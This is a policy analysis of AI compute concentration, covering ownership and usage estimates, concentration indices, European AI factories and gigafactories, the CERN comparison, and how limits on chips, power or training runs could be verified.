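No single party has enough control over Stargate UAE to run it alone. G42 owns the site, which is on land under Emirati law, and OpenAI is to use it. The chips need an American export licence. In June, Epoch AI expected the site to open in December 2026 with 250,000 H100 equivalents and to reach 2 million by the start of 2028. G42, OpenAI, and the American and Emirati governments could each delay the opening or the expansion.

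Some companies that rent computing capacity also rent it out. Microsoft rents CoreWeave's Helios campus in Texas and Nscale's capacity at Sines in Portugal, and it rents some of the capacity it gets from neoclouds to its own customers. Those customers may therefore depend on a company with which they have no contract. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that the word "owner" can also be imprecise, because outside investors hold part of some sites and lenders may have a claim on the chips.

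### How concentrated the ownership is

Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google was the largest owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's total at the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, with Google's own TPUs accounting for nearly 4 million of that.

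Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. They square each participant's percentage share and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A single owner would give an index of 100² = 10,000, and ten equal owners would give 1,000. American competition authorities call a market moderately concentrated above 1,000 and highly concentrated above 1,800. The table applies the index to Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025, when chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e in total.

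| Owner | Million H100e | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.4 | 17% | 289 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | 2.8% | 8 |
| All Chinese companies | 1.0 | 5% | 0–25 |
| Everyone else | 3.4 | 17% | 0–72 |

The last two rows are ranges because nobody knows how many companies share that compute. The upper limits assume that one company owns all the Chinese chips and that no other unlisted owner is larger than CoreWeave. The total is between about 1,250 and 1,350, which indicates moderate concentration.

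These estimates leave out Nvidia's unsold stock but include chips that owners had bought and not yet installed. They also assign smuggled chips to the wrong owners. Epoch separately estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Counting these as Chinese instead of under "everyone else" would raise the Chinese share from 5% to between 6.5% and 13%.

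Rented capacity counts as the landlord's here, so the table gives OpenAI and Anthropic nothing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five frontier developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Million H100e used | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
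| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceXAI |

Google owned about three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but its own AI laboratory may have had less than OpenAI. Google rents much of its compute to other firms or uses it for other products, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

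The concentration index for compute use depends heavily on which users are included. If the five developers were the whole market, it would be about 2,200, which is highly concentrated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation and that the five used 38% of that. Measured against all compute in operation, the five contribute about 325 to the index. The 16 million estimate assumes that installation takes one quarter. If it takes two, 12 million were in operation and the five used about half.

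Renting can concentrate the use of computing capacity without changing who owns it. Moving the roughly 300,000 H100e of Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic raises the index for the five developers by about 140 points but leaves the index for owners unchanged.

The supply of chips is more concentrated than their ownership. Chips designed by Nvidia provide more than half of the world's AI compute and those designed by Google about a fifth, which gives an index of at least 50² + 20² = 2,900. Location is even more concentrated. In May 2025, Epoch AI placed about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in the United States and 15% in China, so the index for countries was at least 5,850. That estimate has a weaker basis than the others because Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) estimate in *GPU Clusters* that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance,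 though they believe it is broadly representative.

### Whether the race shuts others out

Large owners have advantages that reinforce each other. Marciniak describes how a company with a cloud platform can reserve scarce processors, spread its costs over many services, offer credits to developers and build its own model into software that people already use. In *AI and the American Dream*, Myers West told a US Senate committee that the current competition was a "race to the bottom" and that public policy had helped concentrate control of AI in a few Silicon Valley firms.

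Bigger data centres would concentrate control further if frontier models needed the largest sites, only a few companies could pay for such sites, and nobody else could rent anything comparable. Each of these conditions is partly met.

Total computing capacity matters more to frontier developers than having the largest site. Abilene had about 250,000 H100e at the end of 2025, about 15% of what OpenAI was using. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute was used for experiments rather than final training runs, and a developer can spread experiments over many buildings. It can also split a single training run between sites. But all five developers in the table had more than half a million H100e, so a newcomer still needs a great many chips, even without building a giant campus.

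Cheaper training methods help newcomers only to a limited extent. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.79 million chip-hours, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for eight weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. But a richer developer can use the same methods on far more chips. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a developer with a ninth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model after two years, but the leader would have a better model by then.

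Few companies could pay what the leaders pay. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. But a developer does not need to have the money itself if investors and suppliers will provide it. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the growth of frontier compute. However, Anthropic's revenue was growing exceptionally fast, so its experience is weak evidence about financing for a newcomer with no customers.

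Some companies have entered the market as owners of computing capacity. CoreWeave had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022 and about 520,000 three years later. xAI, founded in 2023, had built up capacity equivalent to 550,000 H100 GPUs by the end of 2025. Both had unusual help, CoreWeave from Nvidia, which took a stake in it, and xAI from Elon Musk.

OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier on rented chips, but they signed their first large contracts when chips were easier to get. At $2.35 an hour per chip, the one-year rental price reported in April 2026, 100,000 H100s would cost about $2.1 billion a year. A well-funded start-up could raise that much, if it could find an owner with that many chips available. Renting as much compute as the New Carlisle data centre has now would cost almost $17 billion a year.

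Rental prices for computing capacity rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Together they used 15–20% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and their compute grows a third faster than the world's total, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. Epoch calls this a naive illustration, and a shortage of chips or money might well limit their growth before then. If the two companies did split an 80% share equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would be at least 3,200, and much less capacity would be left for others to rent.

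The best evidence against lasting control comes from models that anyone can download. Since January 2026, the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months, slightly more than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A firm that can't afford to train a frontier model can therefore download and run one that is almost as good, and the developer can't withdraw it afterward.

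Open models spread the ability to use AI more widely than they spread computing capacity, because serving millions of people takes a lot of chips no matter who trained the model. New open models also depend on developers who have enough compute and are willing to keep giving their work away. Several of the best open models come from Chinese companies, which could fall further behind if American restrictions on rented chips succeed.

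### What it costs to have rivals

A single builder would avoid duplicated training, but it would also control all the computing capacity, and any developer or user it refused would have no other supplier. Rival builders prevent this, which may justify some duplicated capacity.

The two quantities have a simple relationship when the rivals are equal. The duplicated share was r × s × (n − 1)/n, with r for the share of hours that goes to training and research and s for the part of that work common to all n rivals. Their index is 10,000/n, so

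duplicated share = r × s × (1 − HHI/10,000)

These are the results if training and research take 66% of hours and half of that work is the same:

| Equal rivals | HHI | Duplicated share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 17% |
| 4 | 2,500 | 25% |
| 8 | 1,250 | 29% |

Duplication can't exceed 33% in this calculation, and adding a second builder produces half of that. Going from four builders to eight halves the index but adds only four percentage points of duplication. The calculation assumes that research takes the same share of hours however many rivals there are. If every rival needed the same amount of research regardless of its size, later entrants would add more duplication.

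Anthropic benefits from having several suppliers. The New Carlisle site provided about 40% of its compute at the end of 2025. Losing it would have been severely damaging, but Anthropic could have continued on Google's chips and other rented capacity. It has since added CoreWeave and SpaceX as suppliers. Using several makes of chip also helps Anthropic bargain, although its engineers have to adapt their software to each one.

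Counting AI companies separately can overstate how independent they are of one another. Google supplies Anthropic with chips, owns part of it and competes with it. Amazon is also a supplier to Anthropic and an investor in it. If two rivals rent computing capacity from the same owner, that owner could cut off both.

Having more American builders also does not limit the American government's power. Even if the ownership index fell to 500, a country under US sanctions still could not rent from any of them. Dispersing power between states would require large sites with chips and owners outside American jurisdiction, which at present mostly means China. Besides the cost of the extra chips, dispersing power may make the race less safe by adding rivals.

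### What competition authorities have done

Merger law is poorly suited to AI partnerships, because a cloud company can gain influence over a developer without buying it. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The agreements gave the cloud companies rights to a share of revenue or ownership, and required the developers to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff didn't accuse any company of breaking the law, but warned that such deals could make it harder for other firms to get computing capacity and for developers to change supplier.

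Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It found that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it. One reason was that OpenAI had recently become less dependent on Microsoft for compute.

Authorities have since paid more attention to the cloud market as a whole. In July 2025 Britain's competition authority concluded that competition in cloud services wasn't working well, and recommended investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft should face special rules. The European Commission opened a similar inquiry under its Digital Markets Act in November 2025, and planned to finish it in about a year. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that the FTC was questioning Microsoft's competitors about its cloud and AI businesses.

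A separate European law, the Data Act, is due to ban fees for switching between cloud providers from January 2027. This should help companies move their data, but a developer moving a training run would still have to find chips elsewhere.

None of these measures requires a cloud company to sell its stake in a developer or to rent chips to a rival. OpenAI has become less dependent on Microsoft mainly by signing contracts with other suppliers. Myers West lists agreements worth $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with CoreWeave, along with a deal with Google. Oracle and Microsoft account for 90% of the combined value of the first four agreements, so OpenAI now has two dominant suppliers instead of one.

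### Countries without large sites

Most countries have no large AI data centre. *Global Data Center Distribution by Region and Operator*, an online overview, counts only 32 countries with specialised AI data centres, though the number depends on what qualifies. Some rich countries have little AI computing capacity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Europe's major known sites together appeared to have less compute than the site at New Carlisle.

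The easiest way to get compute is to rent it from abroad. At $2.35 an hour per chip, a company in Nairobi could rent a server with eight H100s for about $13,700 a month, and distance would hardly matter for most uses. This works well for a small firm, but a government that ran its tax office this way would have to trust both the cloud company and the country where the chips are located.

Other countries host large sites that mainly serve foreigners. Epoch estimated the capacity of the DayOne site in Nusajaya, Malaysia, at 280,000 H100 equivalents in January 2026, about 50 times that of Britain's largest public machine. Malaysian researchers have no automatic right to use the site.

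Governments that want computing capacity to be locally owned usually support private companies. Nvidia calls this business "sovereign AI" and attributed 15% of its data-centre revenue to it in 2025, mostly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. Epoch considers the name a marketing term because companies generally own the projects that governments promote.

Speed may matter more than subsidies for attracting builders. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100 MW site in the United States worth about $10 billion over its life. A year's delay reduced its value by $543 million, while doubling the price of electricity reduced it by $441 million and losing typical state tax breaks reduced it by $338 million. They estimate that a project takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates and 24 months in the United States, and that projects take longest in Germany.

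Their model assumes the site earns nearly $200 million a month at first, about twice Cleanview's estimate for a site of that size. Delay would cost less if rents fell, but the European Union's experience supports the general point. The EU received 76 expressions of interest in its planned "AI gigafactories" in June 2025, the month Abilene received its first chips. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, while the EU had still not formally asked for proposals.

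European capacity is nevertheless growing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that it will reach about 2 GW by the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031, assuming that builders complete most of what they have announced. Many announced projects elsewhere have fallen short, so the 2031 figure is probably too high.

A country can also run an open-weight model on a few hundred of its own accelerators if it accepts being about four months behind, but almost all suitable chips come from companies subject to American law.

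## Sharing facilities or agreeing to build less

A country or company that can't fill a large site alone could share one with others, which reduces the total capacity needed when users are busy at different times. Rivals could also agree to limit what each of them builds, which would save money that firms spend only to keep up with each other. Europe is trying to share facilities on a large scale. Limits remain mostly an idea, and their success would depend largely on whether anyone could check that rivals were keeping to them.

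### What two users save by sharing

Suppose two users each need 80 units of capacity in a busy month and 20 in a quiet one. With separate sites, each has to own 80 units, so they need 160 between them. If their busy months never coincide, a shared site needs only

80 + 20 = 100 units

If their busy months coincide, the shared site needs 160 units and saves nothing. AI developers may well be busy at the same time, since they all want more chips when a better model seems within reach. A weather service and a drug company are more likely to be busy at different times.

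Suppose two users share a site with 100 units of computing capacity, and each is busy in half of all months, independently of the other. In a quarter of months both are busy and together need 160 units, so some of their work has to wait. A team training a model can usually wait, but a company answering customers' questions can't.

The saving also depends on letting users borrow each other's unused capacity. If each has a fixed right to half of the 100 units, the busy user is 30 short while the quiet one leaves 30 idle.

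### Europe's AI factories

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is an EU body that buys supercomputers together with European governments. It oversees 19 "AI factories" in 16 countries, which combine a publicly funded supercomputer with training and technical help, and 13 smaller "antennas". According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), the factories and antennas have attracted €2.6 billion. European investment in supercomputers and AI factories from 2021 to 2027 totals about €10 billion, while Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

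The sites differ in size. Interface's *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025) lists 24,000 Nvidia accelerators at JUPITER in Germany, under 2% of Colossus 2's compute, and 4,480 at MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. Converge Digest reports plans for more than 8,000 accelerators at an Italian site and 400 at a Swedish one. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for digital policy, said that some of the 19 factories were running and others were still being built.

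Companies can apply for time in three ways. EuroHPC JU (2025) gives these limits:

| Type of access | Accelerator-hours | Longest period | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 | 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | 50,000–2,400,000 | 12 months | About 2 weeks after a deadline |

Fifty thousand accelerator-hours would keep about 23 accelerators busy for three months. The largest allocation provides slightly less computing time than the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took. A European start-up could therefore train a respectable model on shared machines, but not a frontier model.

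Start-ups and other small AI companies pay nothing for innovation projects, while other industrial users pay for what they use, according to LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*. Industrial innovation can take up to 30% of EuroHPC JU's total share of computing time (ADR Association, 2025). Scientists apply separately, and expert review of the largest projects takes six months.

When computing time is free, there are no prices to show who needs it most, and Fast Lane serves whoever applies first. Interface also points out that the factories can't match commercial clouds, where customers can buy more capacity immediately. A company whose product suddenly becomes popular can't wait for the next application deadline. The factories are better suited to research and to training medium-sized models.

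### The planned gigafactories

On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC JU invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", which private consortia would build and run with public support. The table gives the terms for each project. Its EU funding figures come from Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). The minimum sizes, which EuroHPC JU described as preliminary, come from its June presentation, *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026).

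| | Medium-sized | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| H100-equivalents in phase one | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| H100-equivalents in phase two | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU funding in phase one | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU funding in phase two | €400 million | €800 million |

Seven gigafactories of the minimum size would together have 600,000 H100-equivalents, about 41% of what Colossus 2 had at the end of November. The EU would pay up to €5 billion and national governments would match it, with another €20 billion expected from private investors. But only the first phase, about €1 billion of EU money, has secure funding. The rest depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028.

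The law behind the programme, Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), ties computing time to money. The EU pays up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, or buys time of equal value, and one or more governments at least match that. The consortium pays the rest and all the running costs. Suppose the equipment costs €2 billion and the EU and the host government each pay 17%:

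EU €340 million + host €340 million + consortium €1,320 million = €2 billion

The EU and the host government then each get 17% of the computing time, and the consortium can sell the other 66%.

EuroHPC JU's governing board, on which the Commission and the participating governments sit, sets the rules for the EU's share. Public bodies and small companies' innovation projects use that share free of charge. Each government allocates its own share. The consortium runs the site, but it needs a public body's approval to change the site's strategic purpose or ultimate ownership, or to sign access agreements with foreign organisations that might threaten EU security. Under the June presentation, a foreign hyperscaler could become the main customer and keep operational control of the capacity it buys. So only about a third of a gigafactory would be a public pool, and the rest would be an ordinary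 cloud business.

Progress has been slow. The deadline for bids was 12 November, but the Commission moved it to 3 December after receiving none, according to unnamed sources in Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). On 5 November EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the medium-sized sites until 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budgets. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports a further extension to 30 December for the large sites. Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" in Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*, but said she understood that governments needed time to find the money. The winners will have up to 18 months to start operating, so most sites probably won't open before 2028.

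Customers may not fill the data centres Europe plans to build. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for purpose* argues that the plan focuses on Europe's past shortage of computing capacity and overlooks demand. Government support for building without committed users can leave data centres idle, as it has in China. The European plan partly guards against this because private investors put up most of the money and won't want to pay for an empty site.

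### One pool or many national sites?

The European programme pools money and rules more than machines. EuroHPC JU describes the AI factories as a future "federated network" that will share resources across borders. For now, its *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* lets applicants request time on only one system. They can choose a less busy machine in another country, which spreads the work somewhat, but they can't combine several machines for one job. AI World warns that the most ambitious projects may need to combine machines because each site is relatively small.

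The sites also offer similar services. Interface examined the first 13 factories and found that nine served at least five industries each, and only one focused solely on its region's main industry. Seven had mostly regional partners. The factories may therefore duplicate staff, courses and software even if all their chips are in use.

National interests will matter more in the gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* explains that a government has to support only the site on its own territory and manages its own share of the computing time. The seven sites should be in at least seven countries. A single builder would probably choose fewer places, with cheap power and good grid connections. Fixed national shares could also leave chips idle in one country while researchers in another wait, as in the example with two halves of 50 units.

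The regulation allows, but doesn't require, governments to give spare computing time to EuroHPC JU for others to use. In April 2026 EuroHPC JU (2026) offered €25 million for a project to coordinate the AI factories, about 1% of the money the factories and antennas had attracted. Nobody can estimate how much capacity Europe is duplicating without knowing how often one site is full while another has room. Gigafactory operators, at least, will have to report each year on what users did with the EU's computing time.

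### The comparison with CERN

When the Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025, it compared them to "a CERN for AI". CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where 25 member states share accelerators that none of them would build alone. Each state pays roughly in proportion to its national income and has one vote on CERN's council.

People use the comparison for different proposals. The Commission's version gives many users time on shared machines. In 2017 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed an international laboratory with its own research programme. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went further in 2023, proposing one secure international laboratory and a ban on developing the most advanced AI anywhere else. Only a ban of this kind would end duplicated training at the frontier, because without it a new laboratory would be one more competitor.

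CERN's members share its results as well as its machine. Its founding convention excludes work for military purposes and requires it to publish what it finds. Members can accept these terms because a discovery in particle physics, such as the Higgs boson, can't be sold and is worth little to any one of them as a secret.

A frontier model is very valuable if it is kept secret. If a shared laboratory published its model, companies that hadn't helped pay for it could use it, and so could hostile armies. If it kept the model secret, its members would have to agree on who could use it and for what. Excluding military work would be difficult, because the same model can write software for a hospital or for a weapon. Politics has affected even CERN, which ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

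CERN's members contribute over a billion Swiss francs a year, less than the five largest American data-centre builders spend in a day. Physicists could not get the collisions they needed anywhere else, whereas AI companies can build their own computing capacity or rent it.

CERN still duplicates some work. Two separate teams built general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, on the same accelerator so that each could check the other's findings, and both found the Higgs boson in 2012. Independent AI teams could likewise share a data centre while trying different methods. That would keep some of the benefit of several attempts without building a separate campus for each.

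The comparison works best for results that members want others to have, such as safety research, tests for dangerous abilities and open-weight models. Similarly, the EU regulation already lets projects that develop open frontier models compete for free time on AI factories and gigafactories, and requires them to make the models widely available in Europe.

### What a limit could cap

An agreement to build less needs a quantity that the parties can count. Chips, power and training runs are the main candidates:

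| Limit on | How to check it | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Makers' sales records, inspections | Smuggling, renting abroad, secret stocks |
| Site power | Satellite images, permits, electricity records | Many small sites, more efficient chips |
| Size of training runs | Developers' logs, inspectors on site | Splitting a run, hiding its purpose, copying another model |

Chips are easiest to count at the factory, because only a few companies make the best ones. Sales records become less useful once the chips leave it. Estimates of smuggling into China suggest that a register could miss enough chips to fill whole data centres, so inspectors would also have to count chips on site.

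Power is easier to observe from outside, but a limit on it restricts computing capacity less as chips improve. 1,000 MW supports about 476,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, and 1.24 million at the efficiency of OpenAI's Abilene site. A builder could more than double its capacity within the limit by replacing its chips. It could also build ten 100 MW sites instead of one large one and train models across them.

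Limiting training runs would address the work most likely to be duplicated and most likely to produce dangerous new abilities. But it would be very hard to check from outside. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. At 40% of their peak speed, New Carlisle's chips would reach that threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 1.62 × 10²¹) ≈ 154,000 seconds, or about 43 hours

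An inspector who knew only the size of such a site could therefore tell almost nothing about whether its user had kept to a limit. The inspector would need the developer's records and a way to confirm that they were complete.

The choice of limit also depends on its purpose. A cap on chips or power reduces the capacity for serving users as well as for duplicated training, while a cap on training runs leaves firms free to build as much as they like for inference.

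### What satellite images and permits can show

Satellite images can show a large site, its growth and roughly how much power it could use. Epoch AI found in November 2025 that the sites it tracked took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power. Inspectors would therefore usually have plenty of time to spot a new giant campus. Permits add details such as the number of generators, and images can show equipment that a builder installed without permission.

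Neither source can show which chips are inside a data centre, who is renting them or whether they are training a model. Permits show only what a builder is allowed to install.

Even power estimates can be too imprecise to prove a violation. Epoch AI's 80% margin of error is a factor of 1.4, so if an agreement limited sites to 1,000 MW, an estimate of 1,200 MW wouldn't be convincing evidence that a site had exceeded the limit. If errors are equally likely in both directions, an inspector would need an estimate of about 1,400 MW to be 90% sure that it had.

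A larger gap is smaller sites, many of which are still missing from Epoch AI's database. Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit on giant campuses, but enforcing a limit on a country's total capacity would also require sales records, electricity data and the right to inspect buildings.

A party that finds a violation needs some way to respond. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals for the United States and China to sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. Such threats might deter cheating, but they would also make mistaken estimates much more dangerous.

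### The agreements and letters of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" to let safety research and institutions catch up. The heads of several other developers, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists then signed an open letter, also called "Pacing the Frontier". As Fudenberg and Koh describe it, the letter urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. These tools include better ways to check what others are doing. The letter didn't commit anyone to building less.

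On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures might make a developer more careful, but none limits its chips or data centres. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

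The United States and China agreed in the same month to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Washington calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could help one government find out quickly whether the other had caused an incident deliberately. The talks could eventually produce limits on construction, but the agreement to hold them doesn't restrain it.

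So none of the three restrains building. The accord's auditors could be useful later if they gained the right to examine training records, because a limit on training runs would depend on those records.

### Antitrust law and the loss of rivalry

Competitors who agree to build less may be breaking the law. American and European antitrust rules normally forbid agreements to restrict output, because customers end up paying more. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a plan by Irish beef processors to cut their industry's capacity by about a quarter. The industry had too much capacity, but the court still found that the plan's object was to restrict competition. AI developers would have a better argument if they were preventing a catastrophe rather than supporting prices, but they would still be taking a legal risk. A law or treaty that imposed the limit would be safer for them.

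An agreement to build less might also suit the largest firms. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. If each firm's limit matched its present capacity, the largest firms would keep their lead and newcomers would have no allowance. Equal limits would be fairer to newcomers, but the largest firms would have to shut down or sell capacity, and they would resist. In a shortage, any tight limit also raises the price of computing for everyone else.

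Sharing a data centre restricts competition less than agreeing to build less, because the companies using it can still develop competing models. But they no longer have operators competing for their business, and whoever runs the site may learn a lot about each company's plans.

A single shared site also puts all its users at risk from one fire, software error or government order. The operator can reduce the physical risk by spreading the pool across several sites. In the earlier example, five sites of 25 units each would still provide 100 units after losing one. Their total of 125 units is more than a single shared site would need, but well below the 160 that separate users need.

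### Whoever stays outside

A limit that covers only some builders gives the others an advantage. If the five American companies that owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 had stopped growing then, while everyone else doubled their capacity each year, the others' share would rise from 29% to 62% in two years:

(29 × 4) ÷ (29 × 4 + 71) ≈ 62%

Outsiders could even grow faster than before, because they could buy the chips that the five companies no longer wanted.

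Chip making is so concentrated that the United States could use its export controls, at least for a few years, to keep chips from countries that stayed outside an agreement to build less. This makes it less likely that those countries would undermine the agreement by building more. China would have little reason to admit inspectors unless the agreement also limited American data centres, which hold most of the world's known capacity.
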